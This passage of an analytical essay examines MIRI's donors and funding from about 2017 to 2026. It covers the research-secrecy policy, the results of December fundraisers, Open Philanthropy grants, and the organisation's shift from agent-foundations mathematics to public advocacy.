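MIRI spent $3 million per work on Larks's list, about nine times as much as the Berkeley centre. The comparison is crude because Larks chose which works to include and MIRI was keeping most of its research private by then.

Larks's verdicts were more favourable than these numbers. In both the 2018 and 2019 reviews, Larks wrote that MIRI's research had been impressive in the past. Larks also thought the work was hard to replace. A company that makes driverless cars will meet some safety problems early and solve them for its own reasons, but it has no reason to study the foundations of reasoning. Larks thought the philosophers' main criticisms of functional decision theory were mistaken, but was persuaded that MIRI's researchers had misunderstood the academic work they criticised.

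Larks and Pace disagreed about how much to trust MIRI's own reports. When MIRI said its progress in 2019 had been slower than it expected, Larks gave the statement little weight, reasoning that organisations differ more in how optimistic they sound than in how well they are doing. Pace thought an unflattering report was more believable than a cheerful one.

Larks also believed that a young organisation should get its money from people who know it well, and turn to less expert donors once it has a record they can verify. MIRI had appealed to the readers of a website from early on, when it had very little they could verify.

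### Belonging

None of these writers said they gave because MIRI's supporters were their friends or because Yudkowsky's writing had changed their lives, but such feelings probably mattered. Many supporters came to MIRI through its founder's essays and fiction, and some had spent hundreds of hours with his ideas before they learned that MIRI needed money.

Some people on LessWrong suspected this at the time. One commenter on Muehlhauser's reply worried that supporters mostly gave out of "positive affect", or warm feeling, towards MIRI. If so, long explanations could only lose it donations, because each statement gave donors another chance to disagree. Another reader was involved with Wikimedia, the charity behind Wikipedia, and said it sought small donations partly because even a small gift makes people "feel like part of the team".

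Karnofsky himself liked the community's way of reasoning and found its style of writing natural. For some years he treated this as a warning, because he suspected that he and the community's members gave too much weight to arguments expressed in their favourite language. He later decided that the community had been right about AI risk, and said that his changing social circle had played a relatively minor part in his change of mind.

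Donors' stated reasons are hard to separate from a sense of belonging, because both would lead people to keep giving when results were scarce. But Cotton-Barratt gave when he thought other AI safety groups had enough money, and by that argument he should have stopped once MIRI had enough too, while someone who gave out of loyalty would have had no such reason to stop.

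## Did giving fall when the research went secret and then stalled?

Between 2017 and 2021, MIRI stopped publishing most of its research, published weaker results than it had forecast, and then told supporters that its newer work had largely failed. If donors were paying for results, giving should have fallen. Gifts from ordinary supporters did shrink, though most of the visible drop had other causes. Meanwhile, MIRI's largest institutional funder more than tripled its yearly support, and two individuals gave about $20 million within five months of that admission.

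### How the research became private

In April 2017, MIRI told supporters in *2017 Updates and Strategy* that it would explore some new directions that year and keep the work private until at least late 2017. Its staff now thought human-level AI was somewhat more likely to arrive before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier. They didn't want to hasten its arrival even slightly, because that would leave less time for alignment research.

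MIRI planned to review the arrangement that autumn, but went much further. In November 2018 Soares announced that most of its research was now "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific expected safety benefit.

His main worry was that nobody can tell in advance whether an idea for making AI safer will also make it more powerful. He compared such ideas to interval arithmetic and probability theory. Engineers can use interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers, to see how large rounding errors can be, but it doesn't speed up any computer. Probability theory can't recognise a picture of a cat, yet machine learning grew out of it. MIRI could safely publish an insight like interval arithmetic, but one like probability theory might help people build dangerous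 systems, and it could take MIRI years to find out which kind it had.

Soares also thought secrecy helped people think. He and MIRI's other researchers had noticed that they shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet checked. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone agreed to keep the discussion private, though this doesn't show that they produced better work. Finally, he argued that explaining half-formed ideas took time and did outsiders little good, since machine learning researchers had no practical use for logical induction either.

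He admitted that the policy would have substantial drawbacks. Hiring would be harder, other researchers would give MIRI less feedback, and donors would find it harder to know whether the work deserved support. These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier. It now seemed workable partly because donors' recent generosity had made money less scarce. The secrecy was therefore partly a result of the giving, which complicates any attempt to measure how donors reacted to it.

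Donors couldn't tell whether MIRI's secret research was valuable or had produced nothing, but if they funded only work they could see, they would give researchers a reason to reveal ideas that might be dangerous. A large funder could have read the private work and vouched for it, but Open Philanthropy's published reasons for its grants don't mention that it did.

### The lead researchers' scores

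Supporters could still follow the mathematics MIRI published. Early each year, its lead researcher forecast MIRI's progress in each area, and later graded the outcome from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). The grade depended on the most important result in the area, so ten small theorems would not earn a high score. Soares made the forecasts until 2017, and Garrabrant took over in MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018).

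| Area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 forecast | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded world-models: how a reasoner can understand a world that contains it | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Robust delegation: building an agent that people can trust with a task | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Subsystem alignment: keeping the parts of a system from working against each other | | | | 2 | 2 |
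| Other | | | | 2 | 2 |

Public progress in 2018 fell short of the forecast in three of the five areas and matched it in the other two. Each of the three older areas got its lowest score in four years. MIRI described the year's public results as interesting but not groundbreaking.

The scores left out research that MIRI did not expect to publish soon. More of the 2018 work stayed private than Garrabrant had expected when he made his forecasts, so secrecy explains some of the shortfall. Garrabrant thought a result by the MIRI researcher Sam Eisenstat deserved a 2, but he counted it towards 2017, when Eisenstat found it, rather than 2018, when MIRI published it. Otherwise embedded world-models would have scored 2 in 2018. Garrabrant may also have been a stricter judge than Soares.

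MIRI published the 2018 scores only in 2019, after the December 2018 fundraiser had closed, so few donors can have reacted to them quickly. It then stopped making forecasts because it couldn't predict how much of its 2019 work it would release, and donors lost a regular, though subjective, measure of whether the research was going as planned.

In MIRI's December 2019 fundraising appeal, Soares wrote that progress had been "slower than expected", though steady, and that he was disappointed not to have more exciting results. As an example of progress, he described noticing that order theory, the mathematics of rankings, was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. He did not name the problems, so donors could not judge how much this mattered.

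### Three December fundraisers

MIRI's December fundraising drives are the most direct evidence of how its supporters reacted. The 2018 drive began within days of Soares's explanation of the secrecy policy, and the 2019 drive opened with his report of slow progress.

| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total raised | $2.50M | $0.95M | $0.60M |
| Donors | 358 | 348 | 259 |
| Cryptocurrency | $1.65M (66%) | $0.06M (about 6%) | Not published |
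| Other money | $0.85M | $0.89M | At most $0.60M |
| Total as a share of that year's spending | 119% | 25% | 10% |

Total donations fell by $1.55 million between 2017 and 2018, and cryptocurrency gifts fell by slightly more. MIRI blamed lower cryptocurrency prices. Other giving rose a little, so these figures show no sign that announcing the secrecy policy reduced donations.

But the figures for other money in 2017 and 2018 are not quite comparable. The poker players who matched donations paid in bitcoin in 2017, so their money counts as cryptocurrency that year, while their $229,000 match in 2018 counts as other money. Excluding money from the poker players, Facebook and employers, other giving fell from roughly $0.75 million in 2017 to $0.56 million in 2018. A $100,000 grant from BERI in 2017 explains about half of the fall. The rest is a modest decline in ordinary gifts, which the matches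 hid.

Full-year figures show less change. Excluding cryptocurrency, MIRI received about $3.4 million in contributions in 2017, according to its *2017 in review* (2018), and about $3.9 million in 2018. After subtracting grants from Open Philanthropy, BERI and the Long-Term Future Fund, about $2 million remains in each year. Secrecy could explain why MIRI had fewer new donors in 2018 but not fewer returning ones, because people who already knew MIRI had less need of new papers to judge it. But the number of new donors would probably have fallen anyway after the 2017 boom.

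A drop in cryptocurrency donations can't fully explain the fall in 2019. Even if nobody gave cryptocurrency that December, other giving fell by a third, from $0.89 million to $0.60 million. The number of donors fell by a quarter, though MIRI counted all anonymous donors as one person and had more of them than before.

Much of this second fall came from a drop in matching money, which supplied about $352,000 of the 2018 total. In 2019 Facebook supplied $45,915, and MIRI did not say how much came from employers. If employers gave $62,000, as they had the year before, matching money fell by about $244,000, or 70% of the whole drop, and donors' own gifts fell by about $107,000, or 18%. This estimate understates the effect of secrecy if secrecy was the reason the poker players' match did not return, but MIRI never said why there were fewer matches.

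### Eight possible reasons for the shortfall

MIRI asked for $1 million in its December 2019 fundraiser and missed the target. In its review of the fundraiser, MIRI suggested eight reasons for the shortfall and said it did not know how much each one mattered. Its own figures make some more plausible than others.

| MIRI's explanation | How well it fits the fall from 2018 |
|---|---|
| Ether was worth much less than in 2017, and some donors were waiting for a better price | Poorly, because cryptocurrency had already shrunk to about $57,000 in the 2018 drive |
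| Secrecy put donors off | Several donors told MIRI so |
| Changes to US tax law altered the size and timing of gifts | Weakly, because the changes took effect in 2018 |
| MIRI had one match with a real condition, down from three | Well |
| MIRI had grown, so an extra dollar seemed less useful | Plausible, because spending had nearly tripled since 2017 |
| One to four large donors strongly affect each drive, and fewer appeared by chance | Plausible, because nobody gave over $100,000 |
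| Some supporters stopped earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income, and began working on the problems directly | Unknown, because MIRI gave no figures |
| MIRI had encouraged people to give early, so some had already given in 2017 and 2018 | Plausible, but MIRI gave no figures |

Some of the donors who complained about secrecy thought the policy was wrong. Others did not necessarily oppose it but felt they lacked the information to compare MIRI with other places they could give. Publishing a few more papers might have satisfied these donors without changing the minds of those who opposed the policy.

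The immediate financial damage was probably small. Even if secrecy caused the entire $107,000 fall in donors' own gifts, the loss was less than 2% of MIRI's 2019 spending. Secrecy may also have prevented growth in giving, but there is no way to measure how much.

MIRI's staff suspected in 2017 that secrecy would make fundraising harder. Before the 2019 drive, one of its researchers said publicly that they would have expected more people to stop donating. Donations up to that point showed little sign of a reaction, since 2017 was a record year and 2018 was also strong.

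### The funder that commissioned reviews

Unlike small donors, Open Philanthropy could pay experts to judge MIRI's papers. Before making its first grant, in 2016, it examined five recent results that MIRI thought were among its best. Four advisers, including Amodei and Christiano, and eight outside academics helped. Daniel Dewey, a staff member, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research and whether it would make AI safer.

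Most of the reviewers thought the mathematics was competent but unremarkable. The main exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on software that proves theorems about its own methods of proof. Open Philanthropy thought the work as a whole was about what a bright graduate student could produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Its advisers agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to very powerful AI within twenty years.

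MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they did not have time for the long discussions needed to understand its approach. The prediction came true, but it would have come true even if MIRI had made no progress, so it gave donors no reason to ignore the reviews.

Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 despite what it called "strong reservations". It had considered $1.5 million a year, enough for MIRI to hire several more researchers. It chose to give something because its judgement might be wrong, because MIRI had drawn attention to the alignment problem when almost nobody else did, and because it wanted researchers to try a variety of approaches. Part of the grant compensated MIRI's staff for the time spent on the review. Open Philanthropy expected to want better evidence within about two years if it was to keep funding MIRI.

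One of the five results was logical induction. No outside academic reviewed it for the 2016 grant because MIRI had not written it up and wanted to keep it confidential. The following year a leading machine learning researcher, whom Open Philanthropy did not name, reviewed it very favourably. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), that review was a large part of the reason for a new grant of $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the previous annual amount.

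This is the clearest case of a large funder giving MIRI more because of a checkable result. Most of the advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, and it said it would not normally give a laboratory that much on the strength of one favourable review. But it now saw a more convincing case that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. It had also made several other AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach.

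In 2019 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $2.65 million over two years, including money it added that November, and said it saw the advantages and disadvantages much as before. Good Ventures gave the same explanation for the 2020 grant. Open Philanthropy did not point to any new result in either year, and a committee set both amounts.

The committee consisted of staff and trusted outside advisers. They read material submitted by several organisations, discussed it, and voted on how to divide a fixed budget among them. Open Philanthropy then averaged the votes, so one enthusiastic member could greatly increase a grant. If four members wanted to give MIRI $1 million and a fifth wanted to give $11 million, MIRI would receive $3 million.

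Open Philanthropy's support rose from $1.25 million a year under the 2017 grant to $4.38 million a year in 2020 and 2021. Most of the increase came from growth in MIRI's budget. In 2017 Open Philanthropy aimed to pay about half of that budget, which implies a total of around $2.5 million. By 2020 the budget had nearly tripled to around $7.3 million, and Open Philanthropy was paying about 60% of it. So MIRI could receive more money by hiring more people, even if Open Philanthropy's opinion of the research stayed the same.

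Some small donors probably took these grants as a sign that experts had looked closely at MIRI's recent work. Open Philanthropy warned against this in *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, last updated in September 2019, five months before the largest grant. It said that individual donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated these organisations, and that it was providing less oversight than it would like.

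### What MIRI reported in December 2020

In November 2018 Soares wrote of the private research that "none of us expect this research to die soon". Two years later, he wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the project "has, at this point, largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main work. He attributed this partly to "a sense that we were moving too slowly", given how soon human-level AI might arrive and how hard the alignment problem seemed. He did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others began looking for something new.

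He was describing the private work begun in 2017, not agent foundations. That work aimed to replace gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that trains neural networks, with a basis for AI that would be easier to align. MIRI continued to publish mathematics. In 2020 Garrabrant published Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel published infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities considered. Donors who had been funding published theorems therefore had less reason to leave than those who had trusted MIRI with the secret work.

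Nine days later, MIRI put the news more mildly to ordinary supporters in its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020), saying that it had made less concrete progress than it expected and was scaling the work back.

MIRI held no fundraiser that winter, so there is no December total to compare with earlier years. It said it would make its case to donors once its plans were firmer, and it did not urgently need the money. Its summary for LessWrong readers, *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), described the funding situation as "good". By 21 December that year, MIRI had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from SFF and about $1.1 million from everyone else.

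The breakdown of that last figure is the strongest sign that ordinary giving had shrunk. The figure probably includes $300,000 from BERI, $100,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, and an anonymous gift in euros, worth about $275,000, that MIRI's *May 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported. If so, all other donors gave only about $425,000. In 2018 such donors gave roughly $1.1 million outside MIRI's December drive, not counting cryptocurrency. The comparison is rough, and the pandemic may have affected giving in 2020. MIRI had also just announced its largest grant, which would have made small gifts seem less necessary.

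### Twenty million dollars, five months later

The MKR gift and Buterin's ether arrived in May 2021. MIRI had published nothing since December that would explain a sudden rise in confidence. Its *May 2021 Newsletter* (2021) announced both gifts alongside "Finite Factored Sets", a major new theoretical result that Garrabrant was not due to present until the following Sunday. The donors might have heard about it privately, though nothing public suggests that they did.

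The timing of Buterin's gift probably had little to do with MIRI, since he gave to many organisations in the same few days. Commenters on *Vitalik Buterin just donated USD54M in ETH to GiveWell* listed about $2 million for the Charter Cities Institute and tokens worth far more on paper for an anti-ageing charity. MIRI's $4.4 million was about a twelfth of what he gave GiveWell. Buterin had supported MIRI since 2017, and because he was giving away a windfall so quickly, he may have relied on opinions he formed years earlier.

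The MKR donor had also supported MIRI before the private projects stalled, and may have decided on the gift before reading the December report. The instalments running to 2025 suggest a long-term commitment to MIRI more than a judgement of one year's work. Without a statement from the donor, it is impossible to tell whether they gave despite knowing about the failure or because they thought MIRI needed time to find a new direction. Either donor might also have given more if the research had gone well.

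Cryptocurrency prices explain the timing of donations better than research results do. In December 2019, ether was cheap and no donor to the fundraiser gave more than $100,000, although Soares still expected exciting results fairly soon. By May 2021, he had given up on the main private project, but the crypto market was near a peak, and two people together gave more than thirty times what the 2019 fundraiser had raised.

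## Did donors stay when MIRI gave up the mathematics?

In December 2025 MIRI asked the public to fund a programme that contained almost no mathematics, and about 350 people gave $1.8 million. MIRI had drawn roughly as many donors in 2017 and 2018. But more than half of the 2025 donors were new, and most of the smaller donors MIRI lists by name had given it little or nothing since early 2021.

### How the mathematics ended

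MIRI began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and spent the next two years reconsidering its plans. During this period, MIRI said that its researchers were following their own ideas and that its leaders found none of these ideas promising enough to concentrate on. When it announced a new leadership team, MIRI (2023) said that technical research was no longer its top priority.

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explained that MIRI gave up the mathematics because its leaders had become more pessimistic about anyone solving the alignment problem in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development "for a very long time". By December MIRI (2024) was saying that alignment research, its own and other people's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". It had decided that the mathematics would come too late to be useful,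 though it did not disown any theorem.

In June 2024 MIRI announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, no longer expected it to produce significant results soon enough. MIRI's leaders had considered hosting the team as a separate group funded only by donors who chose to support it, an arrangement MIRI already had with AI Impacts. That would have let donors decide whether the mathematics continued at MIRI, but the leaders chose to part ways with the team.

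In the comments on the LessWrong copy of the newsletter, MIRI (2024), one reader asked why an organisation that wants to pause AI would stop hosting the research that a pause is supposed to allow time for. Someone from MIRI replied that it still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves. Another reader had drafted an open letter against the decision but, after talking to the team, concluded that the researchers would be better off in their own organisation, where they could raise money and choose their own agenda.

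### Who paid the mathematicians?

The researchers had no such organisation to go to. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote that he had been out of work for a little over a month and had not found funding. He planned to continue his research on tiling agents and opened an account on Patreon, where supporters pay creators monthly. He said he would much rather get money from many people who valued his work than keep justifying it in grant applications.

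Demski's readers were encouraging, but the sums were small. One reader pointed out that Demski would need hundreds of supporters at his highest level to earn a salary. Demski then added a $500 level, and somebody promptly signed up for it.

His post also describes from the inside the private research that donors had funded since 2017. He thought secrecy had slowed the work significantly by cutting it off from feedback. MIRI's researchers had always assumed that something would happen if they found a good enough result, but he never knew exactly what.

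Tallinn and Moskovitz (Open Philanthropy's main funder), who had both already funded this kind of mathematics at MIRI, have given most of the known money for it. Together they gave about $2.35 million through SFF's 2025 and 2026 rounds, though some of the recipients had not worked at MIRI. The Agent Foundations Field Network had applied to SFF on behalf of several former MIRI researchers, but someone involved in the network called its grants relatively small and still expected individuals to apply for money separately.

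MIRI kept some ties to mathematical research. At the end of 2025, it held $192,911 that donors had restricted to Eisenstat's research programme, an arrangement similar to the one it had rejected for the whole team a year earlier. In its audited accounts, MIRI also still describes its work as the study of "the mathematical underpinnings of intelligent behavior". That description is out of date, because most of what MIRI now budgets as "research" is governance work.

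### The first fundraiser in six years

MIRI had planned a 2024 fundraiser but dropped it because its $16 million in reserves would last just over two years. It still invited donations that December, and told readers it would treat them as an early sign of whether people who had funded alignment research in 2019 would support the new strategy. Individual contributions for all of 2024 came to only $173,568. This total is weak evidence of what donors thought of the strategy, since MIRI had also told them it did not urgently need money.

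A year later MIRI did need money. It expected to start 2026 with $10 million and to spend about $8 million that year. Since it likes to hold two years of reserves, it was $6 million short, and it made that its fundraising target. It hoped for $4.4 million from donors and $1.6 million in matching funds from SFF. A higher target of $10 million would have paid for faster hiring.

MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports a final figure of $1,802,437 in donations, 41% of what MIRI had hoped donors would give. With the match, MIRI raised 57% of its target. The announcement gives the total as $3,402,437 in one place and $3,409,437 in another. The larger figure probably includes Tallinn's whole 2025 SFF award of $1,607,000.

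| December drive | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donors | 358 | 348 | 259 | about 350 |
| Total, with matching money | $2.50M | $0.95M | $0.60M | $3.40M |
| Total, without matches other than employers' | about $2.2M | about $0.66M | about $0.56M | $1.80M |
| Total as a share of that year's spending | 119% | 25% | 10% | 44% |

MIRI called its 2025 fundraiser its largest ever, but that is true only if matching funds are included. Donors themselves gave more in 2017, when two-thirds of the money came as cryptocurrency. In 2025 cryptocurrency prices were falling, and MIRI recorded only $118,510 in cryptocurrency donations all year. Excluding cryptocurrency, donors gave about twice as much in 2025 as in 2017, before adjusting for inflation.

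MIRI estimates that 155 of the donors had given before and that they provided 62% of the money, an average of about $7,200 each. The 195 new donors gave an average of about $3,500. About 50 people gave roughly $5,000 or more, and MIRI thanked 18 of them by name. Those 18 included Evans and Schwall, who had both helped fund the summer 2011 donation match, when MIRI was still running the Singularity Summit.

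### Could MIRI have lost the match?

The drive started slowly. About three-quarters of the way through, one supporter publicly calculated that donors had given only $273,000 and at that rate would reach $368,000 by the end, so MIRI would lose more than $1.2 million of the match. The supporter gave about $1,000 and publicised the drive on Twitter. Another reader wondered whether MIRI had a large funder waiting to step in.

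By MIRI's final count, donors gave $514,853 before 25 December and $1,287,584 from that day on, including $582,427 on 31 December. MIRI credits the late surge to donors who rallied to secure the match. Some of it would probably have happened anyway, because American donors must give by 31 December to claim a deduction for that year.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had introduced matching pledges that year, which it defines as a funder's commitment to match outside donations. MIRI told supporters that it would receive the grant only if donors matched it. Someone who works part-time for SFF confirmed during the drive that any unclaimed money would go back to Tallinn. If nobody had given after 24 December, MIRI would have lost about $1.09 million in matching money as well as the late donations.

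That makes it a counterfactual match, unlike most of MIRI's earlier matches. But the same person guessed that SFF would have given MIRI only a little less if MIRI had asked for an ordinary grant instead. So the donors of December 2025 did bring in $1.6 million, because SFF had made that money depend on their donations, but by that guess MIRI could have got most of it through an ordinary grant.

SFF wants charities to ask for matches partly so that it can rely on other donors' judgement. The SFF worker thought a poor response to the match would have made SFF less keen on MIRI in later rounds. Some small donors had probably relied on large funders in the same way. If each group takes the other's gifts as evidence, both can become more confident in MIRI without anyone looking at it more closely.

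### The $12.9 million that followed

In January 2026 a donor approached MIRI with an offer of $2.9 million to complete the fundraiser's goal. Shortly afterwards Moskovitz gave $10 million. These two gifts totaled seven times what the 350 donors had given, and MIRI said all the new money had roughly tripled its reserves. MIRI had expected to hold $10 million. With the two gifts and the $3.4 million from the fundraiser, the total comes to about $26 million, enough for more than three years at its 2026 budget.

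The $2.9 million donor is probably the anonymous Ethereum investor MIRI lists as a 2026 donor, since the amount fits that investor's place in MIRI's ranking, between Buterin and Tallinn. MIRI has announced no other anonymous gift of that size from 2026, though it has not said that the two are the same person. It describes the investor as different from those who gave in 2017, 2018 and 2021, so the investor is not an earlier large cryptocurrency donor who stayed, but may have given smaller amounts before.

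Moskovitz is harder to classify. His money had paid for much of the mathematics, but at the time a committee at Open Philanthropy decided how much MIRI got. MIRI announced the 2026 gift as his own, and it was larger than any grant Open Philanthropy had made to the institute. His name is not on MIRI's lists of top donors, where $10 million would put him third. MIRI did not give his reasons in its announcement, but he paid for both kinds of work in the same year, and gave MIRI more than twelve times as much as he gave the mathematicians through SFF.

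With this much in reserve, MIRI had little need to ask for donations again. None of MIRI's latest posts in early December 2026 announces another fundraiser. MIRI says its count of lifetime contributors rose by 217 between October 2025 and April 2026, then by only 59 up to November.

### A request for a list of results

During the 2025 drive, a commenter suggested that MIRI publish a concrete list of its outputs and budgets for the last several years before seeking large sums from the public. MIRI had kept most of its research private, which the commenter thought might be acceptable to a rich donor who could ask questions privately but was a poor basis for a public appeal. The commenter suggested that MIRI could at least say how many hours it had spent on projects too dangerous to describe and whether they were still going.

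A MIRI employee answered that secrecy was not the main reason it published no complete list. MIRI wanted the freedom to try many unusual things, each with a small chance of success, without justifying every one in detail. It was therefore appealing to people willing to fund a series of experiments against AI catastrophe, knowing that many would fail. The employee said that donors who wanted to buy a specific, known product should give MIRI less.

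The commenter replied that other charities also change their projects often and still explain which ones worked and how they could tell. The employee then said that, in their personal view, agent foundations had been an excellent bet at the time because it produced good research and ideas that other people now use to discuss agents. The employee also considered the book a success, and thought the large research push that failed around 2020 had been worth trying but had produced essentially nothing.

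The employee was candid about the failure but gave the commenter no way to check the successes. Other researchers may adopt MIRI's ideas without making any AI system safer, and MIRI's leaders had just stopped funding them. The financial accounts are little help because they divide spending into research, outreach and administration, not by project.

Donors can at least see more of the new work than they could of the secret research. MIRI spent $350,309 on advertising in 2025, up from $250 in 2024. In November 2026 it launched a campaign against superintelligence with a video intended for cinemas. The LessWrong user rcc welcomed the effort in *rcc's Shortform* (2026) but complained that the video neither defines superintelligence nor explains why it would threaten anyone. Anyone can watch the video and judge that complaint without having to follow a proof. The effect of such advertising on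 the chances of a treaty is as hard to measure as the practical value of a theorem.

### Who did not come back?

The 155 returning donors are the ones who stayed, so at least 104 of the 259 donors to the December 2019 drive did not come back. The number is probably higher, since some of the 155 must have last given in other years.

MIRI's public list of donors who have given $5,000 or more separates "recent" contributors, who gave at least $500 in the five years to April 2026, from "past" ones. Excluding organisations and the largest donors, the list has 64 people and couples as recent and 101 as past. The past group gave more in total, about $3.2 million compared with $2.7 million.

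Thiel's foundation is on the past list, and he has since become openly hostile. For most of the others, the list does not show whether they objected to the change of strategy. They had stopped giving by the spring of 2021, two years before MIRI turned to public communication, and MIRI did not hold another fundraiser until the end of 2025. Some may have lost interest in the mathematics or disliked the secrecy, while others may have run out of money or found another cause.

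People on the past list don't necessarily oppose MIRI either. The list includes Soares, who is MIRI's president and co-wrote its book, and Mowshowitz, who sat on the SFF panel that recommended most of MIRI's 2025 award.

Fewer people stayed than the recent list suggests. Buterin is on it because of the ether he gave in May 2021, about two weeks after the five-year period began. He has given little or nothing since.

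### What were the returning donors loyal to?

After the mathematicians left in 2024, donors who had mainly wanted theorems could support Demski or his former colleagues directly, while those who trusted Yudkowsky and Soares could stay with MIRI. As far as public records show, small donors mostly chose MIRI. This is some evidence that the mathematics had never been their main reason for giving, but MIRI was also better placed to raise money, with a bestselling book, a mailing list and a $1.6 million match, compared with Demski's Patreon page.

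It is harder to tell whether donors were loyal to MIRI's leaders or to the goal of preventing a catastrophe, because the leaders kept pursuing that goal. Personal ties clearly mattered for some. Evans and Borgeson, who have both served on MIRI's board, gave in 2025. But the argument that many small donors had made in public was about how much was at stake, and it never depended on mathematics. Crowley wrote in 2010 that even a slight reduction in the risk of extinction would outweigh other charity. Someone who accepts that argument can fund either logic or advertising, and Crowley is still among the recent contributors.

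Loyalty alone does not explain when donors gave. In 2023 and 2024 MIRI had the same leaders and the same goal, yet contributions other than grants came to less than half a million dollars over the two years. By December 2025 it had published the book, its reserves had fallen, and it could offer a match with a deadline. The 195 new donors were presumably judging the new programme, since they had never funded the old one. Some of the 155 returning donors may have done the same, but MIRI has published no survey of their reasons.
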